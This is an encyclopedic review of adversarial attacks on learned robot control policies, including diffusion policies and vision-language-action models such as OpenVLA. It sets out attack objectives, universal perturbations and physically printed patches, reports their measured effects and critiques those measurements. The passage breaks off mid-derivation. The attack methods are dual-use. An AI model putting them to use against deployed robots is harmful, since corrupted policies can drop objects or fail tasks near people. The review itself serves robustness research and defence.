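# Adversarial robustness of learned robot control policies

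## Learned robot policies, adversarial perturbations and classical planners

A robot control policy maps what a robot observes, such as camera images and joint positions, to its next actions. In a growing number of robots, the policy is a neural network, and small, deliberately chosen changes to its input can make the robot miss its target, drop an object or fall over. Adversarial robustness is a policy's ability to keep working under such changes. Learned policies may fail under attack because their training covered too few situations. If so, classical planners, which compute motion from an explicit model of the robot and scene without learning, might supply the missing examples.

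### How a policy learns

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents a policy as a conditional distribution, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, which gives the probability of each action at time $t$, given the observations so far and a written instruction $l$. Simpler policies omit the instruction. The network's parameters are $\theta$, and the main training methods differ in how they set them.

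Behaviour cloning sets the policy's parameters $\theta$ by supervised learning. An expert, often a person operating the robot remotely, performs a task many times, and the recordings yield pairs of an observation $s$ and an action $a$. In the simplest version, training minimises the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_\theta(s) - a\|^2$ between the network's action and the expert's. This loss does not measure whether the task succeeds, and training never exposes the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes.

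Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a numerical reward. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and training raises the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Much recent work on legged robots uses this method because a simulated robot can fall a huge number of times without breaking any hardware.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. A visual encoder turns the image into features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a decoder produces the motion. Most VLA models learn first from internet images and text, then from robot demonstrations by behaviour cloning. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model with seven billion parameters, learned from 970,000 robot episodes. Many of these models output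 a "chunk" of several future actions at once, which the robot carries out before it processes another image, so a single corrupted frame can determine several consecutive actions.

### Adversarial perturbations and where they enter

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a policy's input or surroundings, optimised to make the policy fail. For camera images, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, state the attacker's problem as

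$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[\, L(\pi_\theta(s+\delta),\, a) \,\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $L$ is the training loss, which the attacker tries to increase. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any pixel value. In the main experiments it is 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 16 of 256 brightness levels. Because the expectation runs over the whole set of recorded observations $\mathcal{D}$, the solution is a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance and applies to every frame. An attacker who can compute while the robot runs can drop the expectation and optimise a new $\delta$ for each image.

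Attacks usually rely on the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, so the perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L)$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted this procedure from many random points on image classifiers, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. For a robot, the loss is only a proxy for task failure, because a large error in one action may do no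 harm if the next action corrects it. A proper test therefore runs the whole task and counts successes.

A pixel budget assumes that the attacker can alter the camera feed. Other attacks change the scene. An adversarial patch is an optimised pattern that covers a small part of the image, and its budget limits its area but not its colours. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, simulate a square patch, 25 centimetres on a side, beneath the object that the robot has to handle, and they model how perspective and occlusion alter its appearance in two cameras. *UniTexture* (2026) describes an attacker who may repaint one object in the workspace but change nothing else. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), the attacker optimises the surface texture of a three-dimensional object so that it misleads the policy from every angle, which matters when the camera is mounted on the robot's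 hand. An attacker can also move objects, or aim light at the camera to corrupt the signal before any software processes it.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the controllers of four-legged robots with pushes on the body, errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and hazardous velocity commands. They used reinforcement learning to train an attack policy that makes the robot fall. They added a penalty for jerky output because the unpenalised policy flipped between extremes in a way that real disturbances rarely do. In this setting, the limits on the size of the perturbations come from field experience, because toppling a 50-kilogram robot with a force of 10,000 newtons would reveal nothing useful about its controller.

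### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the policy's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Developers publish the weights of many robot policies, so this access is plausible. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and has two main options, querying the policy or transferring an attack from another one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) covers a query attacker, who submits images and instructions and observes only the predicted actions. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation on a surrogate policy and hopes that it also works on the target. Liu and colleagues use transfer, though their attacker still needs the simulator's depth maps and camera parameters to render the patch. Kalra and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the target's learning algorithm and architecture but not its weights.

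White-box tests are more informative than black-box tests for judging a policy's robustness. A black-box attack may fail because the policy is robust or because the surrogate was a poor match for the policy.

The attacker's knowledge of any defence matters as much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and no restriction except the agreed threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. Surviving only attacks that existed before the defence is therefore weak evidence of its robustness.

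In a small simulated example, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to knock over a walking robot by pushing it sideways in one direction only, with at most 100 newtons on each axis. They then fine-tuned the controller on those pushes and trained a new adversary against it, this time deliberately allowing pushes in both directions. The new adversary toppled the robot again, mostly from the side that the fine-tuning had not covered. This illustrates how narrow a repair can be, but does not show that the fine-tuning failed against the original pushes.

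### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear policy, which computes an action as a weighted sum of pixel values. Kalra and colleagues use images of 84 by 84 pixels; with three colour channels, that makes 21,168 inputs. Suppose that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, and that the attacker may change each input by 0.03, or about eight of 255 brightness steps. The attacker raises every input whose weight is positive and lowers every input whose weight is negative. Each change then pushes the action the same way, and the total shift is

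$$21{,}168 \times 0.001 \times 0.03 \approx 0.64.$$

If the action runs from −1 to 1, a change that a person might not notice has moved it by nearly a third of its range.

If the changes stay the same size but their signs are random, about half push the action up and half push it down, so they largely cancel. With all weights of size 0.001, the typical shift is $0.001 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{21{,}168}$, or about 0.004, which is about 145 times smaller than the aligned shift. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root, so larger images widen the gap if the weights stay the same size.

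This sum does not include the number of demonstrations. More data would help only to the extent that it changed the weights learned in training, and whether it does is an empirical question.

The worked example is exact for a linear policy, but for a deep one it only gives an intuition about why coordinated changes do so much more than random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same mechanism explains adversarial examples in deep networks, which they argued behave almost linearly around a given input. That explanation does not hold exactly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

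### What a classical planner does

A planner starts from a model of the robot's shape, the obstacles, a start and a goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard abstraction, which treats a robot of any size as a single point moving through a space of configurations. A configuration is the list of numbers that fixes the robot's placement, such as the seven joint angles of a seven-joint arm. The free space is the set of configurations in which the robot touches no obstacle. The planner must find a continuous path through free space from the start configuration to the goal.

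For an arm with many joints, computing the free space exactly is usually infeasible, and a grid over it grows exponentially with the number of joints. Sampling-based planners avoid both problems by testing individual configurations. The rapidly-exploring random tree, one of the best known, begins with a tree that contains only the start configuration. It repeatedly draws a random configuration, finds the nearest point in the tree, extends a short branch from there towards the random draw, and keeps the branch if it is free of collisions. Once a branch reaches the goal, the planner traces the path back to the start. Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023) explain in *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* that such planners are typically guaranteed to find a path if one exists, given unlimited time. They perform poorly in narrow passages because random draws seldom land there.

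Trajectory optimisation treats the whole motion as one mathematical problem. In the notation of *A Survey of Optimization-based Task and Motion Planning* (2024), the optimiser chooses states $x_0, \dots, x_T$ and controls $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} L_{\text{path}}(x_t, u_t) + L_{\text{goal}}(x_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The cost might penalise effort or jerkiness, and $f$ encodes the robot's dynamics. Further constraints fix the start and the goal and keep the robot a minimum distance from every obstacle. The optimiser begins with a rough trajectory and improves it step by step. It can stop at a local optimum, and if that first trajectory is poor, it may return an invalid path even where a valid one exists. Engineers therefore often use a sampling-based planner to find a rough path and an optimiser to refine it.

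Model predictive control solves a similar problem repeatedly while the robot moves. At each step, the controller measures the current state, computes the best controls for a short period ahead, and carries out only the first of them. If something knocks the arm off course, the next calculation starts from the arm's new position, so the new trajectory corrects for the disturbance.

All three methods need to know where things are. A simulator provides this exactly, but on a physical robot a perception system has to estimate it from sensors. If that system is a neural network, it is also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A planner doesn't use pixels directly, but if a policy trained to imitate its trajectories takes camera images as input, an attacker can still perturb those images.

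### Three properties to keep apart

Clean success is the share of trials that a policy completes when nobody attacks it. Robustness to natural variation concerns the disturbances that the world produces without any intent, such as changed lighting, sensor noise, a displaced cup or a chance push. Robustness to an adversary concerns the worst disturbance within a stated budget. Mądry and colleagues express the last of these as a training goal,

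$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted perturbations. Natural robustness would have an average over random $\delta$ in place of the maximum. In the linear example that substitution is the difference between 0.004 and 0.64.

Training a network to perform well on average may do almost nothing for its worst-case performance. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training it on adversarial images cut the error to 17.9% (against a one-step attack, which is a fairly weak test). Robots also show a gap between average and worst-case performance. One of the walking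 controllers that Shi and colleagues attacked had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in rough underground terrain, yet sequences of small adversarial errors could make it fall on flat ground. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a manipulation policy called LaWAM succeeded in 99% of trials with a clean scene, 92% with a random patch and 42% with a patch optimised on a different policy.

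A policy that withstands every small pixel change may still fail when somebody bumps the camera, because the shifted view changes pixels by far more than the perturbation budget allows. Evaluations need to report the clean success rate alongside robustness to both pixel changes and camera shifts, since a policy that often fails without an attack can show only a small drop under one.

There are three main proposals for making policies more robust, each based on a different explanation of why they are fragile. If the training data covers too few situations, the remedy is more data, which planners can compute in quantity. If the problem is that demonstrations mostly show smooth, successful execution, the generated data should include disturbances and the motions that recover from them. The third explanation is that sensitivity to optimised changes is a separate problem that needs a direct defence,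 such as adversarial training, in which the policy learns from perturbations optimised to make it fail. Policies trained on many ordinary trajectories should resist attack without special measures if the first explanation is right, but will remain easy to break if the third is.

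## What adversarial images do to policies learned from demonstrations

A manipulation policy receives far more numbers from its cameras than from its joint sensors, so attacks on policies learned from demonstrations usually target the image. Kalra and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of behaviour-cloning algorithms under such attacks, testing five algorithms on the same three tasks with the same attack budget. They used the universal-perturbation objective given above, so one precomputed pattern had to work on every frame.

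### One fixed pattern against five algorithms

The five algorithms turn an observation into an action in different ways. Plain behaviour cloning outputs a single action. LSTM-GMM adds a recurrent network that retains information from earlier frames. It outputs a mixture of probability distributions, so it can represent several ways of doing the same task. VQ-BeT compresses short sequences of actions into a small set of codes. A transformer predicts the codes from recent images, and a decoder turns the codes back into actions.

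Researchers call the remaining two algorithms implicit because they reach an action iteratively instead of computing it in one pass. Implicit Behaviour Cloning (IBC) learns an energy function $E_\theta(s,a)$ that is low for the actions a demonstrator would take. To choose an action, IBC draws many candidates and searches for the one with the lowest energy. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a plausible sequence of actions remains.

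The attack on each algorithm raised that algorithm's own training loss, which is the squared error of the action for plain behaviour cloning and the error in the predicted noise for Diffusion Policy. Kalra and colleagues altered the images from two cameras, one in front of the robot and one on its wrist, but not the robot's position readings.

The tasks come from Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. In Lift, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a drink can from a large bin into a smaller one. Square is the hardest because the arm has to fit a square nut over a rod. Each condition had 150 trials, with 50 starting positions for each of three random seeds. The budget was 0.0625. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

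| Algorithm | Lift, clean | Lift, attacked | Can, clean | Can, attacked | Square, clean | Square, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

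On Can and Square, the attack eliminated nearly all the success of every algorithm that could otherwise do the task. The drop was clearest for Diffusion Policy, which had the highest success rate without the attack and fell from 0.96 to 0.01 on Square. Kalra and colleagues report a loss of more than 90% for all algorithms on these two tasks. This is right for four of them, but IBC almost never succeeded on either task even without an attack.

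Lift requires less precision than Square, since a gripper that arrives slightly off centre can still close on the cube. Average success over the five algorithms fell from 0.94 to 0.33 under attack. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT kept a little under half of their successes, but these two averages are rough because results varied widely between seeds (standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.35). Success on Lift also doesn't show that the policy's actions stayed correct. The attack may have distorted them enough to cause failure on Square but not on Lift.

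Kalra and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget on Lift from 0 to 0.125. Plain behaviour cloning and LSTM-GMM lost much of their success at small budgets, where the pattern is barely visible in the image. VQ-BeT lost less, and IBC lost the least.

### Random noise and transferred perturbations

To test whether any noise of this size would do damage, Kalra and colleagues drew random patterns within the same budget, and most of the policies hardly reacted. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 96% of trials on Square both with and without random noise. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 64% of trials on the same task with the noise and 50% without it, which gives some idea of how much these rates vary by chance between runs.

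LSTM-GMM is the exception, since random noise alone cut its success on Lift from 0.95 to 0.41. At least on that task, it isn't robust to natural variation either, so the adversary can't account for all of its collapse under attack.

The random-noise control also matters for judging transfer attacks. Kalra and colleagues ran 90 trials for each pair of different algorithms. Transfer was weak on Lift, where plain behaviour cloning, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT all kept success rates of 0.93 or above, whichever other algorithm the pattern was made on. The paper's headline figure for Lift, a reduction of up to 88%, comes from LSTM-GMM, which fell to 0.11 under a pattern made on IBC. Random noise alone had already lowered LSTM-GMM to 0.41, so much of that reduction is not due to transfer.

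Transfer was much stronger on the harder tasks, and patterns made on Diffusion Policy did the most harm. They cut plain behaviour cloning to 0.01 on Can and 0.04 on Square, LSTM-GMM to 0.11 and 0.00, and VQ-BeT to 0.50 and 0.22. On Can, a pattern made on plain behaviour cloning reduced Diffusion Policy to 0.31. On Square, patterns from the other four algorithms left Diffusion Policy between 0.87 and 0.93, so an attacker without a diffusion policy to make patterns on would have achieved very little against it.

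Kalra and colleagues also attacked each policy with patterns computed on a second policy, which was trained with the same algorithm but had different weights, and ran 60 trials for each. On Lift, Diffusion Policy succeeded 97% of the time, up from 47% when the attacker had its exact weights, and plain behaviour cloning succeeded 77% of the time, up from 7%. On Square, their success rates fell to 12% and 7%. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have protected these policies fairly well on Lift, the easy task, but hardly at all on Square, the hard one.

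It is unclear why patterns transfer between algorithms with such different losses. All five algorithms use a ResNet-18 image encoder, though each trains its own copy. Kalra and colleagues list shared visual features and similar architectures, losses and behaviour on the task as possible causes, and leave the question to later work.

### Are implicit policies more robust?

Kalra and colleagues conclude that implicit policies resist attack better than explicit ones, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. IBC succeeded in 2% of clean trials on Can and in none on Square, so those tasks can't show whether it is robust. The case for IBC therefore depends on Lift, where its success rate fell from 76% to 69% under attack, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

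Diffusion Policy is also implicit, and it lost half its success rate on Lift and nearly all of it on other tasks. VQ-BeT, an explicit algorithm, did about as well as Diffusion Policy on Lift. The remaining evidence comes from one algorithm on one easy task, and that algorithm fails about a quarter of its trials even without an attack.

The result on Lift still needs an explanation. Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC's sampling of many candidate actions gives it some redundancy against a fixed pattern. Another possibility is that the attack suited IBC badly. The loss that it raised is

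$$-\log \frac{e^{-E_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{-E_\theta(s,a)} + \sum_j e^{-E_\theta(s,\tilde a_j)}},$$

which compares the demonstrated action $a$ with randomly drawn alternatives $\tilde a_j$. A pattern can increase this loss by making $a$ look slightly worse than a close neighbour. The robot's search would then settle on the neighbour, and on Lift the neighbour is probably good enough. An attack aimed at the outcome of the search, and not at the training loss, would help to separate the two explanations. The comparison did not include one.

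### Why denoising does not protect a diffusion policy

There was some reason to expect diffusion policies to be hard targets. They begin each decision from fresh random numbers and reach an action only after many steps, so the attacker cannot know the intermediate values in advance. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, had already shown that this offers little protection. If $I$ is the camera image, $x_K$ the initial noise and $\mathcal{R}^k$ one denoising step, the policy's action sequence is

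$$\tau = \mathcal{R}^0\big(\mathcal{R}^1(\dots \mathcal{R}^{K-1}(x_K, I)\dots, I),\, I\big).$$

The randomness affects the actions being generated, but every step uses the same image $I$. An attacker who corrupts $I$ therefore biases every step consistently, and later steps cannot correct earlier ones because they depend on the same corrupted image. Kalra and colleagues explain why a fixed pattern works on Diffusion Policy in much the same way.

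The real obstacle for the attacker was computation. Optimising a perturbation through the entire chain requires a gradient through every step. On one Lift policy with a transformer as its denoising network, this took about 70 seconds per attack, and the policy still succeeded every time unless the attacker aimed for one particular wrong action. Chen and colleagues instead attacked a single step, chosen at random:

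$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_k \, \big\| \epsilon_\theta(\tau^* + \epsilon_k,\, k,\, I+\delta) - \epsilon_k \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\tau^*$ is a good action sequence, $\epsilon_k$ is the noise mixed into it for step $k$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. If the estimate is wrong at a typical step, the finished action will usually be wrong too. This attack took under two seconds and did more damage, cutting success on the same policy from 1.00 to 0.62, or to 0.02 when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong action.

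Chen and colleagues tested 20 published diffusion policies, with 50 trials per condition and a perturbation budget of 0.03, about half of what Kalra and colleagues later used. A perturbation fixed in advance reduced one transformer policy's success rate on the Can task from 0.92 to about 0.1. Another transformer policy, which had to assemble a small stand and hang a tool on it, fell from 0.86 to zero. Random noise of comparable size left the two policies at 0.88 and 0.82. Perturbations computed separately for each image were more effective and reduced most of the transformer policies' success rates to zero or nearly zero.

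Two policies learned from each set of demonstrations, one with a transformer as the denoising network and one with a convolutional network. On Lift, the attack cut the transformer policy to 0.02 but left the convolutional policy at 1.00. On Square, the same attack left the transformer policy at zero and the convolutional policy at 0.54. Each pair learned from identical data, so the difference must come from the network or its training.

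The choice of demonstrations made no consistent difference. Four of the tasks had one dataset from proficient operators and another from a mixed group of people. With the mixed data, the convolutional Square policy did worse under an attack that targeted no particular action (0.08 versus 0.38), while the transformer policy on Can did better under a fixed perturbation (0.46 versus 0.10).

Chen and colleagues also tried to find which part of the policy is vulnerable. The denoising network depends on a feature vector produced by the image encoder. On 1,000 training images, they measured how far this vector moved under random noise and under attack, for one policy that the attack defeated (Can) and one that resisted it (Lift). Large shifts in the vector accompanied successful attacks, which suggests that the encoder is the weak point and the denoising network just passes on its errors. This is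 only a correlation, based on two policies for different tasks, but it is consistent with later findings in much larger models.

Patches gave more mixed results. Chen and colleagues optimised patches covering about 5% of the image, then placed them on the table as thin boxes six centimetres across. On Can, an optimised patch cut a convolutional policy's success rate from 0.98 to 0.16, while a patch of random noise cut it only to 0.90. On the tool-hanging task, the optimised patch cut the transformer policy's success rate from 0.86 to 0.02, but the random patch alone cut it to 0.12. The transformer policy could barely cope with an unfamiliar object in view, so optimising the patch added little. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

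### Patches against vision-language-action models

VLA models learn from far more images and robot recordings than the policies above and have correspondingly larger visual encoders. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that an attacker can still succeed with access to the encoder alone. Earlier patch attacks on OpenVLA worked backwards from the robot's actions, so they needed the entire model's weights and some knowledge of how it encodes motion or of the arm it controls. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) needs neither the weights of the language model behind the encoder nor any information about the robot.

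A VLA model divides the camera image into small tiles and computes a vector, called an embedding, for each one. It does the same for each piece of the written instruction. Let $p_i$ be the embedding of tile $i$ in the clean image, $p'_i$ its embedding once the patch is in view, and $w_j$ the embedding of the $j$-th piece of text. EDPA maximises a weighted sum of two quantities. One is the average change in how well the tiles match the words,

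$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|,$$

and the other is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(p_i, p'_i)/c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(p_i, p'_j)/c)},$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant. The second quantity grows as the patched image's tiles stop resembling their own clean versions and become harder to tell from other tiles. Neither expression contains an action, a joint or a motor command. The attacker scrambles what the encoder passes on, and whatever the rest of the model does with it is likely to be wrong.

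Xu and colleagues tested the attack on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (multi-step tasks). They ran 50 trials of each task and repeated them with three seeds. The patch covered about 5% of the image. They attacked OpenVLA; OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that also uses a wrist camera; and $\pi_0$, a separate model with two cameras. The table converts their failure rates to success rates and averages them over the four suites. For the last column, the attacker computed the patch on the general model that developers had fine-tuned to produce the target.

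| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch | EDPA patch from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% | 70% |
| $\pi_0$ | 85% | 81% | 54% | 76% |

OpenVLA failed every trial. The older attacks, which had access to the whole model, made it fail in 92% to nearly 100% of trials depending on the suite, so access to the rest of the model gave them no advantage. A patch optimised on the Spatial suite also made OpenVLA fail every trial in the other three suites, so the attacker did not need images of the target task.

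Random patches also lowered OpenVLA's success rate, by 21 percentage points, so about a quarter of its total loss under EDPA reflects poor robustness to an odd square in the image rather than to the adversarial pattern. The random patch is also a useful baseline for the last column. A patch computed on the base model left $\pi_0$ with 76% success, only about five points below its result with a random patch, so very little of the adversarial effect remained after fine-tuning, while much more of it remained for OpenVLA.

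Xu and colleagues also compared attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each region of the image. In OpenVLA, a random patch left these maps mostly stable. The EDPA patch drew attention to itself and away from the arm and the objects, from the first layer to the last.

It is tempting to credit the second camera for the better results of OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$, and Xu and colleagues suggest this themselves, while noting that the models differ in other ways. The test was also rather artificial for these two models. Because the view from the wrist changes as the arm moves, the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, where a real patch would appear in both views in geometrically consistent positions. (They also fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to withstand the attack, with partial success.)

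### Patches that resemble a robot arm

Xu and colleagues saw shapes like a robot arm in their patches, although the objective included no term for one. They suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the appearance of arms. Robot datasets are small compared with internet image datasets, and a fixed camera records the arm in every frame. On this explanation, $\pi_0$ resisted best because its pretraining had included wrist-camera images, which made its visual data more varied. This is a concrete proposal for how narrow data might produce an adversarial weakness, but a comparison of three models that differ in many respects can't establish it.

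*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack on the same observation, that a VLA model steering from camera images has to locate its own arm before it can plan a motion towards an object. The first objective of the patch is to weaken the features that the encoder computes for the real arm. The second is to make the patch's own features resemble those of an arm, both in appearance and in their closeness to words such as "robot" and "claw". If this succeeds, the model plans its motion from the wrong starting point. Without the first objective, the attack performed little better than the baselines, presumably because the real arm was still too prominent.

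A patch optimised on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial suite was tested on eleven other models, with 500 trials each. The average failure rate was 61.6%, compared with 15.1% for a random patch and 37.5% for the best earlier attack. Failure rates varied widely between architectures. The three other versions of OpenVLA failed in at least 99.6% of trials. The four versions of UniVLA, which represents actions differently, failed in 74% on average, ranging from 25% on the Goal suite to 100% on Object. The four versions of CronusVLA failed in 21% on average, compared with 8% without a patch. CronusVLA processes several frames at once and outputs continuous actions, either of which might help, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

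In a second test, Fu and colleagues optimised the patch on photographs of real robots, then applied it to twelve models, only in simulation. The average failure rate was 63.7%. Patches from the earlier attacks caused failure rates of only 18% to 21%, not far above the 16% for a random patch, evidently because they were overfitted to the images used to make them. CronusVLA again mostly withstood the new patch.

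As a baseline for their attack, Fu and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a robot arm, with no optimisation, and OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 16% to 66%. The same picture hardly affected UniVLA or CronusVLA, whose failure rates all stayed below 16%. Part of OpenVLA's problem is therefore an ordinary confusion that a second robot in the background might also cause, and varied training data could plausibly fix that part.

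Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also looked for a patch that works across architectures, and optimised it in a feature space that different models share. They report that it transferred between models, tasks and camera viewpoints, including on physical robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes natural-looking patches that steer the robot towards an action the attacker chooses. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps an adversarial pattern around a sphere in the workspace and optimises it using only the model's outputs.

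The position of a patch matters as well as its pattern. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) optimised patches for OpenVLA in two positions. A patch attached to the robot's arm made every trial fail, and one that imitated a small object in the scene made about 75% fail. They also perturbed the image and the instruction together so that the model's representations of the two no longer matched, and at least 95% of those trials failed.

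Yan and colleagues also tested several kinds of ordinary image noise. Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel, produced failures in 48% of trials. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, produced failures in 85%, more than the optimised object patch. Because the patch did less harm than this crude noise, its failure rate is little evidence about adversarial robustness in particular. The failure rates are also uncertain because there were only five trials per task, each trial ended after 200 control steps, and the results include no failure rate for clean images. Xu and colleagues measured a clean failure rate of about 25% for OpenVLA on the same benchmark, and the short time limit may have raised it in Yan and colleagues' trials.

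### Partly observed tasks and printed patches

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker has a dataset of images covering the whole task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run, from which it had to design one patch that would stay in place for the rest of the run. Runs on the Long suite lasted up to 520 steps, so the attacker might see less than a tenth of the task.

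The patch sits where the model's attention is strongest. It is designed to shift that attention away from the objects named in the instruction. It is also designed to push the arm in the direction that would bend its path most sharply, on the reasoning that good manipulation is usually smooth. Wang and colleagues present both aims as proxies for task failure. In the first frame after the patch appeared, the arm's direction of motion had usually turned by 30 to 60 degrees, and an arm that far off course may be unable to recover even if the patch then disappears.

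With 30 frames, the attack made OpenVLA fail in 81% of simulated trials on average, compared with 59% with 10 frames. With 10 frames, the Spatial suite had the lowest failure rate, 33%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to short motions that let the robot correct small deviations. With 30 frames, its failure rate rose to 74%, almost the same as the Goal suite's 73%. The attack also worked on Hume, a VLA model with a different architecture, causing failure rates of 82% to 86% with 30 frames. Compressing or blurring the image before it reached OpenVLA left the average failure rate almost unchanged, at 79% and 80%.

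These percentages include trials that would have failed anyway, and the simulation results include no clean failure rate for comparison. On the Long suite, an older attack used as a baseline and limited to 10 frames produced a failure rate of 12%, yet Xu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both found that OpenVLA fails on that suite 45% to 48% of the time with no patch in view. The set-ups must differ somehow, so failure rates from these papers are not directly comparable.

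The physical trials are easier to interpret because their results include the success rate without the patch. Wang and colleagues ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm with an overhead camera. They printed the patch at 18 by 18 centimetres and mounted it on a rigid stand in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. They ran 50 trials with the patch and 50 without it for each of two tasks.

| Task | Successes without patch | Successes with patch |
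|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 36 of 50 (72%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 29 of 50 (58%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they show that the effect can survive printing, real lighting and a real camera. The conditions strongly favored the attacker, because the patch faced the camera and the attack used the opening frames of the run and the model's internal attention maps. The attack needs those maps, so it does not apply to a model whose internals are secret.

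The physical trials also lacked a printed control patch with a random or ordinary pattern, so some of the drop may come simply from having an unfamiliar square in the workspace. In simulation, a random patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 21 percentage points on average. If it had the same effect on the real arm, the optimised pattern would still account for more than half of the drop on each task.

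## The case that too little data leaves policies exposed

Xu and colleagues suspected that narrow robot datasets had made OpenVLA vulnerable to their patches, but a comparison of three models could not show whether they were right. A result from statistical learning theory supports their suspicion more firmly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that a training set can be large enough for almost perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and still be far too small for accuracy under attack, whatever the learning algorithm.

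### A task that one example can teach

The proof concerns a simple classification problem with two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, which could be pixel values. An unknown vector $\theta^*$ of length $\sqrt{d}$ separates the classes, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Every input is a noisy copy of this vector or of its negative:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,$$

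where $g$ is independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. In a large image, the noise can therefore swamp the signal in any single pixel, and a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many pixels.

The learning rule multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results. From $n$ examples it obtains the weights

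$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \theta^* + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, g',$$

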